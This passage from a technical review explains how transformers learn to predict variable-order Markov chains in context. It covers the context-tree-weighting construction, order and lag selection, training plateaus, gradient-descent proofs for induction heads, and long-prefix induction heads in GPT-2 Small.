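$$\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac{7}{8} + \frac{1}{21}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{6}{7}$$

A suffix-matching head with k = 1 would return a frequency of 1 for b. CTW gives a lower figure because three cases leave some doubt about the probability of b after a, and because there is still a small chance that the alternation is a coincidence.

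### The optimal prediction as a weighted sum

The usual way to get a prediction from CTW is to compute the probability of the sequence with each possible next letter added, then divide by the probability without it. A transformer would have to repeat much of the calculation for every letter. Zhou and colleagues proved that the same prediction is a weighted sum with one term for each suffix length. If s_l is the current suffix of length l, the probability of the next letter a is

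$$P(a) = \sum_{l=0}^{D} \omega_l\, \frac{N(s_l, a) + \alpha}{N(s_l) + \alpha S}$$

The fractions are the order-l estimates with α added to every count. Each weight ω_l is the probability, given the sequence so far, that s_l is the final suffix in the true tree. The weights add up to one because exactly one of the current suffixes is final. In the example, ω₀ is 1/21 and ω₁ is 20/21.

Zhou and colleagues give the weights through the ratio between neighbouring lengths:

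$$\frac{\omega_l}{\omega_{l-1}} = (1-\lambda)\, c_l \cdot \frac{p^e(s_l)\, \prod_{q s_{l-1} \ne s_l} p^w(q s_{l-1})}{p^e(s_{l-1})}$$

The factor c_l is 1/λ for l = D, where branching has to stop, and 1 for shorter lengths. The longer suffix gains weight if trees usually branch, and if splitting the shorter suffix explains the letters better than keeping it whole.

The product in the numerator runs over the siblings of the current suffix, the suffixes of the same length that differ only in the oldest letter. They are included because a tree that splits s_{l−1} for one oldest letter has to split it for every letter. The evidence for a split therefore comes partly from suffixes that don't match the current context.

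Consider two sequences of 15 letters, again with D = 1 and λ and α equal to 1/2:

- a c b c b c b a c b c b c b a
- a c c b b c b a c c b b b c a

Both sequences end in a, and in each, c followed the two earlier a's. Leaving out the first letter, each contains two a's, six b's and six c's. The heads for lengths 0 and 1 would therefore return the same CTW counts at the last position if they also left out the first letter. But in the first sequence, b follows every c, which is strong evidence that the current letter matters. In the second, b and c have the same mix of successors. The order-1 weight is 0.999 and the probability of c is 0.71 in the first sequence, compared with 0.30 and 0.51 in the second.

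Statistics for the current suffixes alone are therefore not enough to compute the exact optimum. They can still give a good approximation, since large differences like this one are less likely when the current context has occurred many times.

### Recovering the counts

The hand-designed network gets the missing counts from what Zhou and colleagues call backward statistics, the frequencies of the letters just before each earlier match.

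These frequencies form a chain. If there are N(s) earlier matches of a suffix s, and a share r of them came right after the letter q, then the longer suffix qs has r · N(s) earlier matches. The chain starts with the length of the sequence, which the network can get from the position code. For a b c a b b c a b, it works like this:

| Length matched | Matches | Letters just before the matches | Next letter to add | Share | Matches at the next length |
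| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | a, b, c, a, b, b, c, a, one blank | b | 3/9 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | a, a, b | a | 2/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | c, one blank | c | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | b | b | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | a | b | 0 | 0 |

The blanks are matches at the start of the sequence, where no earlier letter exists. For a suffix of length l, the chain gives

$$N(s_l) = n \cdot r_0 \cdot r_1 \cdots r_{l-1}$$

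where n is the length of the sequence and r_j is the share found at length j. Multiplying N(s_l) by the forward frequencies then gives the count for each letter. At length 2, two matches and frequencies of 1/2 for b and 1/2 for c mean one case of each.

A sharp head for length 5 would return b with a frequency of 1, although it finds only a partial match. The recovered count of 0 in the last row also solves this problem, because it makes the smoothed estimate for length 5 equal to 1/3 for every letter, regardless of the head's output.

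The feed-forward layer after the second attention layer does all this multiplication, because an attention head can average vectors but can't multiply two numbers produced by other heads in the same layer. The feed-forward layer approximates the products, then computes the smoothed estimates and the logarithm of p^e for each current suffix. Logarithms keep the numbers manageable. At CTW's average compression rate of 0.7165 for D = 3, a window of 512 letters has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁹.

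### The remaining D layers

After two layers, every position has the estimates and the p^e values for its own suffixes, but not the values for their siblings. The other D layers in the construction collect the siblings' values, starting with the longest suffixes.

The layer that handles length l has one head for each letter q in the alphabet. Each head attends to the latest position where the last l letters were q followed by the current suffix of length l − 1, and copies the logarithm of p^w from there. With three letters, one head attends to the current position and the other two attend to siblings. The feed-forward layer can then compute the ratio between ω_l and ω_{l−1}. It also computes p^w for the suffix of length l − 1, which the next layer uses.

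After the layer for length 1, all the ratios are available. A final feed-forward step turns them into weights and adds up the estimates. The whole network has D + 2 layers, or seven for suffixes of up to five letters.

A copied sibling value is missing one case, because the head copies it from a position where the next letter had not yet appeared. In the a b a b a b a example, the latest b is at position 6, and by then an a had followed b only twice. The order-1 weight would be 24/25 instead of 20/21, and the prediction for b would be 0.860 instead of 0.857. In longer sequences, a single missing case usually matters less.

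These upper heads also match suffixes. They retrieve one stored number from the most recent match, whereas the second-layer heads average over all matches to estimate frequencies.

### What trained networks need

The construction may explain why attention-only networks do poorly on variable-order chains. Without a nonlinear step after the matching heads, a two-layer network can only add their outputs with fixed coefficients before the final softmax. Fixed coefficients are enough for a fixed-order chain, where the same suffix length is always right, but a variable-order chain needs coefficients that change with the context.

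To test how much of the construction a network needs to predict well, Zhou and colleagues built hybrid networks with some layers designed by hand and the others trained. The hand-built layers supply the frequencies and counts directly, so the trained part mainly has to learn how to weight them. Hybrids with two hand-built layers predicted about as well as ordinary two-layer transformers. Some hybrids did better, with far fewer trainable parameters. Versions without the count information did worse.

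These results show that the statistics from the second layer are sufficient for a two-layer transformer's performance, and that counts are a useful part of them. They do not show that an ordinary transformer recovers counts through backward statistics. Akyürek and colleagues probed networks trained on random automata for counts, but nobody appears to have done the same for networks trained on variable-order chains.

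There is less evidence that trained networks use the construction's upper layers. For D = 3, the full construction needs five layers, but the trained five-layer network did slightly worse than the four-layer one, with a compression rate of 0.7245 against 0.7220. If training had found the level-by-level algorithm, the fifth layer should have visibly improved compression. The two-layer networks cannot run that algorithm, yet they come close to the optimum. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is not the only possible one, and trained networks may well combine the estimates in some other way.

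Another experiment suggests that transformers learn the weighting from the training data rather than copying CTW. Zhou and colleagues generated chains with a random maximum order between 1 and 3, and for each final suffix they gave one randomly chosen letter a probability of zero. They ran CTW with its standard setting of α = 1/2, which is wrong for such data. Transformers trained on these chains clearly outperformed CTW, even with two layers.

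Some of the advantage could come from handling forbidden letters better. Once two different letters have followed a final suffix, the third letter can never follow it. After 20 cases without the third letter, CTW's estimate for that suffix still gives it a probability of 0.5/21.5, or about 2 per cent. A feed-forward layer can learn to bring this probability much closer to zero, because it isn't tied to one smoothing formula. The comparison is therefore not entirely even, since a version of CTW designed for forbidden letters would presumably do better too.

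### Choosing one order for the whole sequence

In a context tree, the relevant suffix length can change at every step. In a simpler problem, the order is the same for the entire sequence, but the network must infer it. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on 300-token sequences from Markov chains of order 1 or order 3, chosen with equal probability. Each chain had new random transition probabilities.

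Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older tokens don't affect the next one, so a network could use the order-3 frequencies for both kinds of chain. Deora and colleagues tested whether it did by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output on new chains and the frequencies for each suffix length. The output was closest to the order-1 frequencies on order-1 sequences and to the order-3 frequencies on order-3 sequences. A second experiment with orders 1 and 2 and 200 tokens gave similar results.

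Their explanation is Bayesian, like CTW. The optimal prediction is again a weighted sum, with each order weighted by its probability given the sequence. The evidence for an order k is approximately

$$\ln p(X \mid k) \approx \text{fit} - \frac{S^k (S-1)}{2} \ln T$$

where the fit is the log-probability of the sequence under its own order-k frequencies, and T is its length. The second term penalizes complexity, because an order-k chain has S^k separate distributions to estimate. With three letters and 300 tokens, the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. By this approximation, the order-3 model has to improve the fit by more than 0.45 per token to win. If the older tokens really matter, the gain in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the correct order eventually wins.

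CTW makes the same trade-off without a separate penalty. In the a b a b a b a example, choosing between order 0 and order 1 for the whole sequence gives exactly the same ratio of 20 to 1. When longer suffixes are possible, CTW can combine one letter of context after a with two after b, whereas Deora and colleagues' predictor weighs orders that each apply to all contexts.

The preference for the simpler order comes from the training mixture. A network trained only on order-3 chains did not use order-1 frequencies when given an order-1 sequence, as the Bayesian account predicts, because the older tokens always mattered in its training data. Networks trained on mixtures learned the order-1 frequencies even when order-1 chains were rare. As these chains became more common, networks took longer to learn the order-3 frequencies, and some kept making predictions close to the order-1 frequencies.

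The most informative tests use short sequences. In a long order-1 sequence, both sets of frequencies approach the same true probabilities, so the network's output would be nearly the same whichever set it used. For a network trained on 400 tokens, the two sets differed most in short contexts, where the output clearly followed the order-1 frequencies.

The same network responded less clearly to orders it had not seen in training. On order-4 sequences, it used order-3 frequencies. On order-2 sequences, its output was almost equally close to the order-2 and order-3 frequencies. At 300 tokens, the relative gap between the closest and second-closest frequencies was 0.11, compared with 1.62 for order 1 and 1.07 for order 3. This could mean the network has learned order-2 matching as a by-product, but a mixture of order-1 and order-3 estimates might also be close to the order-2 frequencies.

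Deora and colleagues leave open which components choose between the orders. They describe a two-layer construction that computes the frequencies the choice depends on, and they trained two-layer networks with several heads in the first layer and one in the second. These small networks also distinguished the orders, but on order-3 sequences their output followed the order-3 frequencies less closely than the output of deeper networks did. One sharp matching head with a fixed suffix length could not provide exact frequencies for both orders, so partial matches or some other mechanism must contribute.

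The preference also appears in tasks other than suffix matching and in larger networks. Deora and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear regression and simple random grammars. They also gave the language model GPT-4 examples that fitted two rules, one that copies the first bit of a string and one that takes the majority of three bits. On new strings where the rules give different answers, GPT-4 mostly followed the simpler rule. A suffix-matching circuit can't explain these cases, so models may choose between simple and complex hypotheses through different mechanisms in different tasks.

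### Choosing which past position matters

Sometimes the question is which earlier token matters, and not how many. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, studied chains in which each new token depends on just one of the last m tokens, chosen at random. The distance back to that token is the lag. Write w_g for the probability of lag g, and π(b, a) for the probability that the token a follows when the chosen earlier token is b. The next token then has the probability

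$$P(x_t = a) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g\, \pi(x_{t-g}, a)$$

The table π is the same for all sequences, so the network can store it in its weights during training. The lag weights w are new in each sequence, so the network has to infer them from the context. In suffix matching, by contrast, the next-token probabilities themselves come from the current sequence.

Each token in the sequence gives some evidence about the lags. If the token is likely after the one two steps back but unlikely after the one just before it, lag 2 is the better explanation. D'Angelo and Flammarion call the share of the explanation that a lag receives its responsibility:

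$$\gamma_t(g) = \frac{\pi(x_{t-g}, x_t)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m} \pi(x_{t-h}, x_t)}$$

Adding up the responsibilities and applying a softmax gives an estimate of the lag weights. This is one step of mirror descent, an optimization method that multiplies each weight by a factor and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The step starts from equal weights for all lags:

$$\hat w_g = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\, m \sum_t \gamma_t(g)\right)}{\sum_{h=1}^{m} \exp\left(\eta\, m \sum_t \gamma_t(h)\right)}$$

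The learning rate η controls how strongly the evidence shifts the weights.

The sequence a b a b a b a can also be predicted using two possible lags, 1 and 2, and a table in which a token repeats the chosen earlier one with probability 0.9. From the third letter onward, every letter equals the one two steps back and differs from the one before it, so at each of these five letters lag 2 gets a responsibility of 0.9 and lag 1 gets 0.1. With η = 1/3, the estimated weight of lag 2 is 0.94, and b gets a probability of 0.85 as the next letter. This is close to CTW's 6/7, but it is based on letters repeating after two steps rather than on b following a.

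D'Angelo and Flammarion build the method into a three-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. The first head attends to the last m positions, and its score for each is the logarithm of the corresponding entry in π. The softmax of these scores gives exactly the responsibilities, which the head stores in a separate slot for each lag. The second head averages the slots over the sequence. The third head uses these averages as its attention scores for the last m positions, so its attention weights are the estimated lag weights. The output layer then applies π. The first step also appears in an earlier construction for *selective induction heads*, which D'Angelo published with others in 2025.

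The third head lies between the two basic kinds of attention. Like a lag-copy head, it attends to fixed distances regardless of the tokens there, but the rest of the sequence affects which distances get the most attention.

The exact Bayesian average over lag weights has no simple formula for these chains. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that one step with η = 1/(m + 1) agrees with a linearized version of it to first order when there is little evidence, but the agreement weakens quickly. In the seven-letter example, starting from a uniform distribution over the possible lag weights, the exact average for lag 2 is 0.84 instead of 0.94. The transformer construction therefore divides the summed evidence by the sequence length and learns a scale for it. A few more steps of mirror descent bring the estimate closer to the Bayesian average. Running the method to convergence makes the estimate worse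 again, because it then finds the single best set of weights instead of averaging over plausible ones.

D'Angelo and Flammarion trained transformers from scratch. These resembled the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned table, and deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. This is more direct evidence of a selection mechanism than in the other two cases. Deora and colleagues compare outputs with known frequencies, and Zhou and colleagues show that certain statistics are sufficient, but neither identifies the attention weights that implement the selection.

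With three letters and a maximum lag of 5, the lag model has 10 free parameters, compared with 486 for a full order-5 chain, but it can't represent tokens that matter only in combination. Because each past token adds its own contribution whatever the others are, the model can't express a rule such as "a follows if the last two letters are equal, and b follows if they differ". A head that matches suffixes of length two can estimate this rule from a few examples of each pair.

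## How suffix matching develops during training

Small transformers learn to use one preceding token before they learn to use two. Before each advance, the loss (the average of ln(1/p), which training reduces) barely improves for a long time, then drops suddenly. Benjamin Edelman and four colleagues documented this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer, attention-only networks on order-1 chains and, throughout training, compared the networks' predictions with those of simple counting rules.

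An untrained network gives all letters about the same probability. The loss first falls quickly to the level of the order-0 estimate, which uses only the overall letter frequencies. It stays near that level for a long time, then falls again almost to the optimum. Two different predictors can have the same loss by accident, so Edelman and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and each estimate. On the plateau, the output was clearly closer to the order-0 estimate than to the order-1 estimate. At the second drop, it became closer to the order-1 estimate. One-layer networks never had a second drop.

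Longer contexts add more stages. On order-2 chains, networks with three heads per layer first made uniform predictions, then moved through the order-0, order-1 and order-2 estimates in turn. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) found the same pattern on order-3 chains, where the plateaus matched the losses of the order-0 to order-3 estimates.

### Which layer forms first

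Edelman and colleagues looked for the reason in a smaller model without a softmax. The model has a weight v for each distance, and these weights determine what the first layer copies. It also has a weight W for each pair of letters, which determines how strongly the second layer responds to that pair. For the order-1 estimate, the v weights must be concentrated on one step back, and the second layer must respond only to pairs of equal letters. At the start of training, all the v weights are equal, and so are all the W weights.

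For two letters, they calculated the first two steps of gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. The first step changes W about four times as much for equal letters as for different ones. It does not change v usefully, because while W responds to all pairs alike, it makes no difference which letter the first layer copies. The v weights only shift towards distance zero, the current letter. The previous letter gets the largest weight only in the second step, once W responds differently to equal and different letters. The second layer therefore forms first and provides the training signal for the first layer.

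This also suggests why networks pause at the order-0 estimate. A flat W combined with a v at distance zero counts all letters regardless of context, which is that estimate. Edelman and colleagues believe that something similar happens in transformers, but the evidence is weaker because it was less clear that the second layer forms first, and the small model spent little or no time on the order-0 plateau.

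They also tested whether the plateau helps or hinders later learning. Some chains make letter frequencies uninformative. With two letters, for example, if a is as likely to change to b as b is to change to a, both are equally common in the long run. Networks trained on chains without this signal learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The order-0 solution therefore seems to slow later learning rather than help it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of data differ in other ways. When all letters are equally common, for instance, no context is rare, which alone could speed up learning.

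### Why training stalls on shorter contexts

Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus by the shape of the loss. They prove that a network that computes a lower-order estimate is at a nearly stationary point, where the gradient almost vanishes and gradient descent hardly moves. The proof starts from the derivative of the loss L with respect to any weight θ:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \big(p_\theta(a) - p(a)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ln p_\theta(a)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

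The first factor is the error in the predicted probability of token a, and the second is how the prediction responds to a small change in the weight.

Suppose c follows "a b" with probability 0.8 and "c b" with probability 0.2, and both contexts are equally common. A network that has learned only order-1 matching predicts 0.5 after every b, so its error is −0.3 after "a b" and +0.3 after "c b". If a small change in any weight affects both predictions equally, the two errors cancel and the gradient is zero. To improve, the network has to distinguish the two contexts, which requires a first-layer head that copies the older token and a second layer that compares it. If neither exists yet, a small change to one of them alone has no effect.

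The softmax adds to the problem. When a position has almost no attention weight, a small change in its score hardly changes that weight, so a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token gets little gradient signal to attend two tokens back.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces the order-1 case to two weights: δ for the first layer's attention to the previous token, and β for the second layer's use of what the first layer copied. In a simplified calculation, the first term that affects the loss is the product βδ, so the starting point is a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss still falls in some directions. A more careful calculation gives small additional terms that push both weights in the right direction.

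A product like this is enough to produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop. If the loss falls by βδ, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other's value. Starting from 0.01, both take 4.6 units of time to reach 1. Halfway through that time, both are at 0.1, so the loss has fallen by only 0.01, compared with 1 at the end.

Varre and colleagues' theorem covers a simplified two-layer disentangled transformer whose first layer attends by position alone. With an attention scale c and sequences of length T, the size of the gradient at the order-j solution is at most of the order

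$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid \text{last } j \text{ tokens}) - \hat p_j\,\big\|^2 \;+\; T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c}$$

The first term comes from the sampling error of the order-j estimate, and the second from attention that is not perfectly sharp. Both vanish if c grows in proportion to T. The paper gives an exponential rate for the sampling error, but the mean squared error of a frequency normally falls only as 1/T. At that rate, the gradient would shrink more slowly, as 1/√T, but the conclusion stays the same.

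They also followed the heads of such a network on order-2 chains with five tokens. Both first-layer heads started by attending evenly to all earlier positions. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, and at the last drop one of them switched to the token two steps back.

The theorem does not explain why the previous token came first. In these chains, the older token alone is as informative as the latest one, and Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a network that matches only the older token is also nearly stationary. Their result describes the loss at particular points, but doesn't show whether training reaches them, how long it stays there or how it leaves. It also assumes very long sequences, while those in the experiment had only 32 tokens. They acknowledge that it is unclear which estimate even trained transformers compute on such short sequences.

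### What gradient descent provably finds

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer can learn by gradient descent which earlier position to copy from. In their task, each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities for the current token. The arrangement of parents, called the latent dependency graph, is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has new probabilities. For example, in an order-1 chain, each token's parent is the token before it, and in a list of questions and answers, each answer's parent is its question.

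The first layer has a score for every pair of positions. How strongly the gradient favours attention from position i to position j depends on

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(x_j = s,\, x_i = s')\right] - 1$$

where π(s′ | s) is the probability of s′ after the parent token s, and μ(s′) is the overall frequency of s′. If j is the parent, g equals the χ²-mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. For any other position it is smaller, because information can only be lost over intermediate steps. The parent's score therefore grows fastest, until the softmax gives it nearly all the attention.

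Take two equally common kinds of two-letter chain. In one, each letter repeats with probability 0.9, and in the other, it changes with probability 0.9. The formula gives these values:

| Steps back | Repeating chain | Alternating chain | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |

One step back gets the most support, but three steps back also gets some. This matches an observation by Edelman and colleagues that, shortly before the second drop in loss, the first layers of their transformers favored odd distances, although only a distance of one is useful. Even-numbered distances help in repeating chains and mislead in alternating ones, so their effects cancel out.

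Nichani and colleagues prove that the attention to each parent comes within a constant times 1/T of 1, and that the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. The result rests on several simplifications:

- Only two tables of weights are trainable, the first layer's scores for pairs of positions and the second layer's scores for pairs of tokens. All other weights are fixed in the pattern that Nichani and colleagues had seen in fully trained networks.
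- Training finishes the first layer before it starts on the second.
- The second layer begins with a slight preference for equal tokens, so the matching is already there in weak form.
- The gradient is an average over all possible sequences, as if the training data were unlimited, and sequences are long compared with the vocabulary.
- Every token can follow every other with at least some minimum probability, the parent must make a noticeable difference, and the distribution of chains treats all tokens alike.
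- The last token is drawn evenly from the vocabulary, and only the prediction after it counts.

The proof does not extend to tokens with several parents, as in order-k chains, because it would have to account for what makes the first-layer heads differ from one another. For this case there are only a construction and experiments. In networks trained on examples with two and three parents, each first-layer head learned to attend to a different parent.

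Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved a result for several parents by building this difference into the starting weights. Their network has one first-layer head for each distance in a window, and an unusual feed-forward layer with one weight for every small set of these distances. The second layer scores an earlier position by adding up the shares of all the sets on which its context agrees with the current one. Training proceeds in three stages:

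1. The feed-forward layer selects one set of distances, whose share approaches 1 exponentially fast.
2. The first-layer heads for these distances sharpen their attention, at a polynomial rate.
3. The second layer's attention scale grows, eventually only very slowly.

Chen and colleagues call the result a generalized induction head. It averages the tokens that followed earlier contexts matching the current one at the selected distances. If those distances cover exactly the last k positions, this is a suffix-matching head.

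The selected set need not contain all the parents. In the simplest case, where all contexts are equally common, the network selects the set with the largest value of

$$\frac{I(\text{set})}{S^{\,\text{size of the set}}}$$

where I is the χ²-mutual information between the tokens at those distances and the next token, and S is the size of the vocabulary. The denominator penalizes larger sets because their contexts recur less often. With three letters, suppose the information is 0.2 for the latest token and 0.5 for the last two together. The values are then 0.067 and 0.056, so the network matches only the latest token, even if both matter. The penalty does not shrink as sequences get longer. The network can therefore settle on too short a context even when there is plenty of data for a longer one.

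Chen and colleagues also make strong assumptions. They again train the parts in stages on unlimited data, with long sequences and a minimum probability for every transition, though they report similar results when they trained everything at once in experiments. They describe the initial difference between the heads as a slight break in symmetry, but with three heads and a window of three, their condition requires each head to start with at least 98.8 per cent of its attention on its own distance. In the theorem, the lag-copy heads therefore largely exist from the beginning, and training selects among them and sharpens them.

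The main training result in *What One Cannot, Two Can* covers only order-1 chains. The proof makes assumptions about the chains similar to those of Nichani and colleagues. It also assumes that the feed-forward part already works perfectly and that the query, key and value matrices already have the right form. Training adjusts only one score per distance in the first layer, then a single attention scale in the second, and the first stage omits layer normalization. Under these conditions, gradient descent finds an ordinary induction head. Ekbote and colleagues leave a full explanation of how networks learn higher orders to future work.

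*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) argues that simplifications such as freezing some weights, or choosing starting weights that keep the heads independent, hide how the heads influence one another during training. The paper analyses several heads together as they move from one saddle point to the next, in a task where some past positions matter more than others. This analysis is directly relevant to how lag-copy heads divide the distances among themselves, but less relevant to how a later head matches what they copied.

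### Previous-token and induction heads in a task without memorization

In natural text, a network can often predict a repeated phrase from memory, so it's hard to tell when it has learned to search the context. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task that rules out memorization. The context is a list of random vectors, the last of which is correlated with one randomly placed earlier vector. The network has to output the vector right after that earlier one, apart from some noise and a fixed linear map. All the context vectors have the same distribution, so the network can find the match only by comparing earlier vectors with the last one.

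The loss of transformers on this task stays flat, drops sharply and then levels off. Gonon and colleagues measured how closely the heads resembled a previous-token head and an induction head, and both scores rose to nearly 1 as the loss fell. The previous-token head was always in an earlier layer than the induction head. The pattern held for networks with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings delayed or prevented learning, but every network that solved the task had both heads.

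The circuit also helped with a different task. Gonon and colleagues froze everything between the input and output layers of a trained network and retrained only those two layers to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train one from scratch.

Gonon and colleagues' theory covers only the second half of the circuit. They fix a perfect previous-token head and the value matrix, remove the noise, and train the matrix that compares vectors. They prove that if the training error goes to zero and some other technical conditions hold, this matrix approaches the direction that separates the correct match most clearly from its closest competitor. The matrix's size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At that rate, the closest competitor's attention relative to the match falls roughly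 as one over the square root of the number of steps, so 100 times more training makes the head only about ten times as selective. The theory does not explain the sharp drop in loss in deeper transformers. Because the task requires matching only one vector, it also cannot show how a network learns to compare longer suffixes.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a learning time for a related task with item-label pairs. When only the three weights that matter are trained, they emerge in a fixed order, and the time until all three have emerged grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context.

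### When a network recalls its training chains

Most of the experiments on Markov chains use an unlimited supply of new chains. In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) instead trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of between 1 and 10,000 order-1 chains with 30 states, and tested them on new chains. They also varied the width of the vectors from 8 to 512.

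Networks trained on few chains memorized the probabilities of those chains and did badly on new chains, especially if the networks were wide. Networks trained on many chains but with a width of 32 or less could neither memorize the chains nor learn to estimate the probabilities of new ones. Only networks with enough width and enough chains learned to estimate these probabilities, and the change was abrupt. The attention pattern of an induction head appeared only in these networks. Networks that memorized spread their attention evenly over the whole context.

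Attention spread evenly over the context gives a network the overall letter frequencies, which may be enough to identify a familiar chain. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes four strategies. A network can recall the most similar training chains or estimate a new one, and it can do either using single letters or pairs of letters. A low loss on the training chains therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to match contexts.

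The number of chains matters because it determines whether fixed facts about particular letters are useful. Lepage and colleagues showed this by training networks on a single chain while randomly renaming its states in every sequence. These networks did about as well on new chains as networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains, because after renaming they could work out which state follows which only from the current sequence.

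Language models cannot memorize all their training text either, but that text repeats much less regularly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that batch size and context length together predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. If the same holds for longer suffixes, heads that match them should be harder to learn, because longer strings repeat less often.

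### Variable-order chains

No one has yet proved that training produces the circuits for variable-order chains. In October 2026, *Learning Source Structure* still described Zhou and colleagues' work on these chains as a construction and an empirical finding about learning.

Extending the existing proofs to variable-order chains would take more than longer suffixes. Each proof ends with a single matching head that compares the same positions in every context. Even in Chen and colleagues' network, the selection happens once, during training, and then applies to all sequences. In a network for variable-order chains, the heads for several suffix lengths and the feed-forward part that weighs their estimates would have to develop together.

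The explanation of the plateaus would also have to change for variable-order chains. A network that matches too short a suffix generally makes errors in every context of a fixed-order chain, but in a variable-order chain it makes errors only where the short suffix is not enough. Only those contexts can provide a training signal for longer matches, and the signal should be weaker when there are fewer of them.

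## Heads that match longer contexts in language models

Heads that respond to more than one matching token also occur in models trained on ordinary text. The best-documented one is in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Layer 5 contains two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5 (the layer number followed by the head number, both counted from zero). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that one matching token is enough for head 5.5, while head 5.1 responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row match. The paper calls head 5.1's behaviour long-prefix induction.

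### Long and short matches in GPT-2 Small

The clue came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to a recognizable pattern in the text. In a smaller model, for example, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for "board". After "blackboard" has appeared in a text, the feature is active on the next "black" and makes the model more likely to predict "board" next.

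For GPT-2 Small, they trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads, joined into one long vector. The direction d of a feature therefore consists of 12 slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. The share of head k in feature i is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, they looked at text examples for the ten features with the largest shares. The top features of head 5.1 included induction features that were active where at least the last two tokens had appeared together earlier in the text.

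Ten features interpreted by eye are only weak evidence, so Kissane and colleagues also tested the idea without autoencoders. First, they built sequences of random tokens containing a repeated string of a chosen length, and measured the average attention to the token that followed the string's first occurrence. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and over 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token. The standard prefix-matching test can't detect this difference.

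They then took real examples of long matches from the training text and replaced the second-to-last matching token with a random one, so that only the latest token still matched. The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

Kissane and colleagues also measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its output, passed straight to the model's output layer, raises the score of the token that induction would predict. This effect increased sharply with longer matches for head 5.1 but stayed roughly constant for head 5.5. The measurement excludes what later layers do with the head's output.

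The last test used a random sample of ordinary text and looked at the positions where a head put more than 0.3 of its attention on some token other than the start token. Most of these cases were matches of two or more tokens for head 5.1 and one-token matches for head 5.5, so the difference isn't limited to artificial sequences.

### How close head 5.1 is to a suffix match

Head 5.1 behaves much like a suffix-matching head with k = 2, but it is stricter than the hand-built circuit in one respect. When only a partial match is available, a very sharp head in the hand-built circuit still attends to it, but head 5.1 mostly doesn't. Its attention must go somewhere else, probably to the start token.

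A start token with a constant score, like the one in the circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues, would produce this threshold. One matching token would score below the start token and two would score above it. The figures for real text give a rough idea of the size of the step. An attention weight of 0.05 means odds of about 1 to 19 against everything else, and 0.55 means odds of 11 to 9. The second matching token therefore multiplies the weight of the match by about 23, which corresponds to adding 3.1 to its score before the softmax. (This treats the averages as if they came from one typical case.)

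The same reasoning suggests another explanation for the difference between the two heads. Both could compare the last two tokens, but with a lower threshold in head 5.5, so that matching one token is enough for a candidate to receive most of its attention. A sequence with two candidates, one matching one token and the other matching two, would distinguish the explanations. A head that compares only one token would divide its attention evenly between them, while a head that compares two with a low threshold would favour the longer match.

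It is also unknown whether a third matching token affects head 5.1, and how information about the second token reaches it. Kissane and colleagues studied the heads' outputs and left the computation of attention patterns to future work. They also estimate that at least 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Small do several unrelated things, so head 5.1 may do more than "long-prefix induction".

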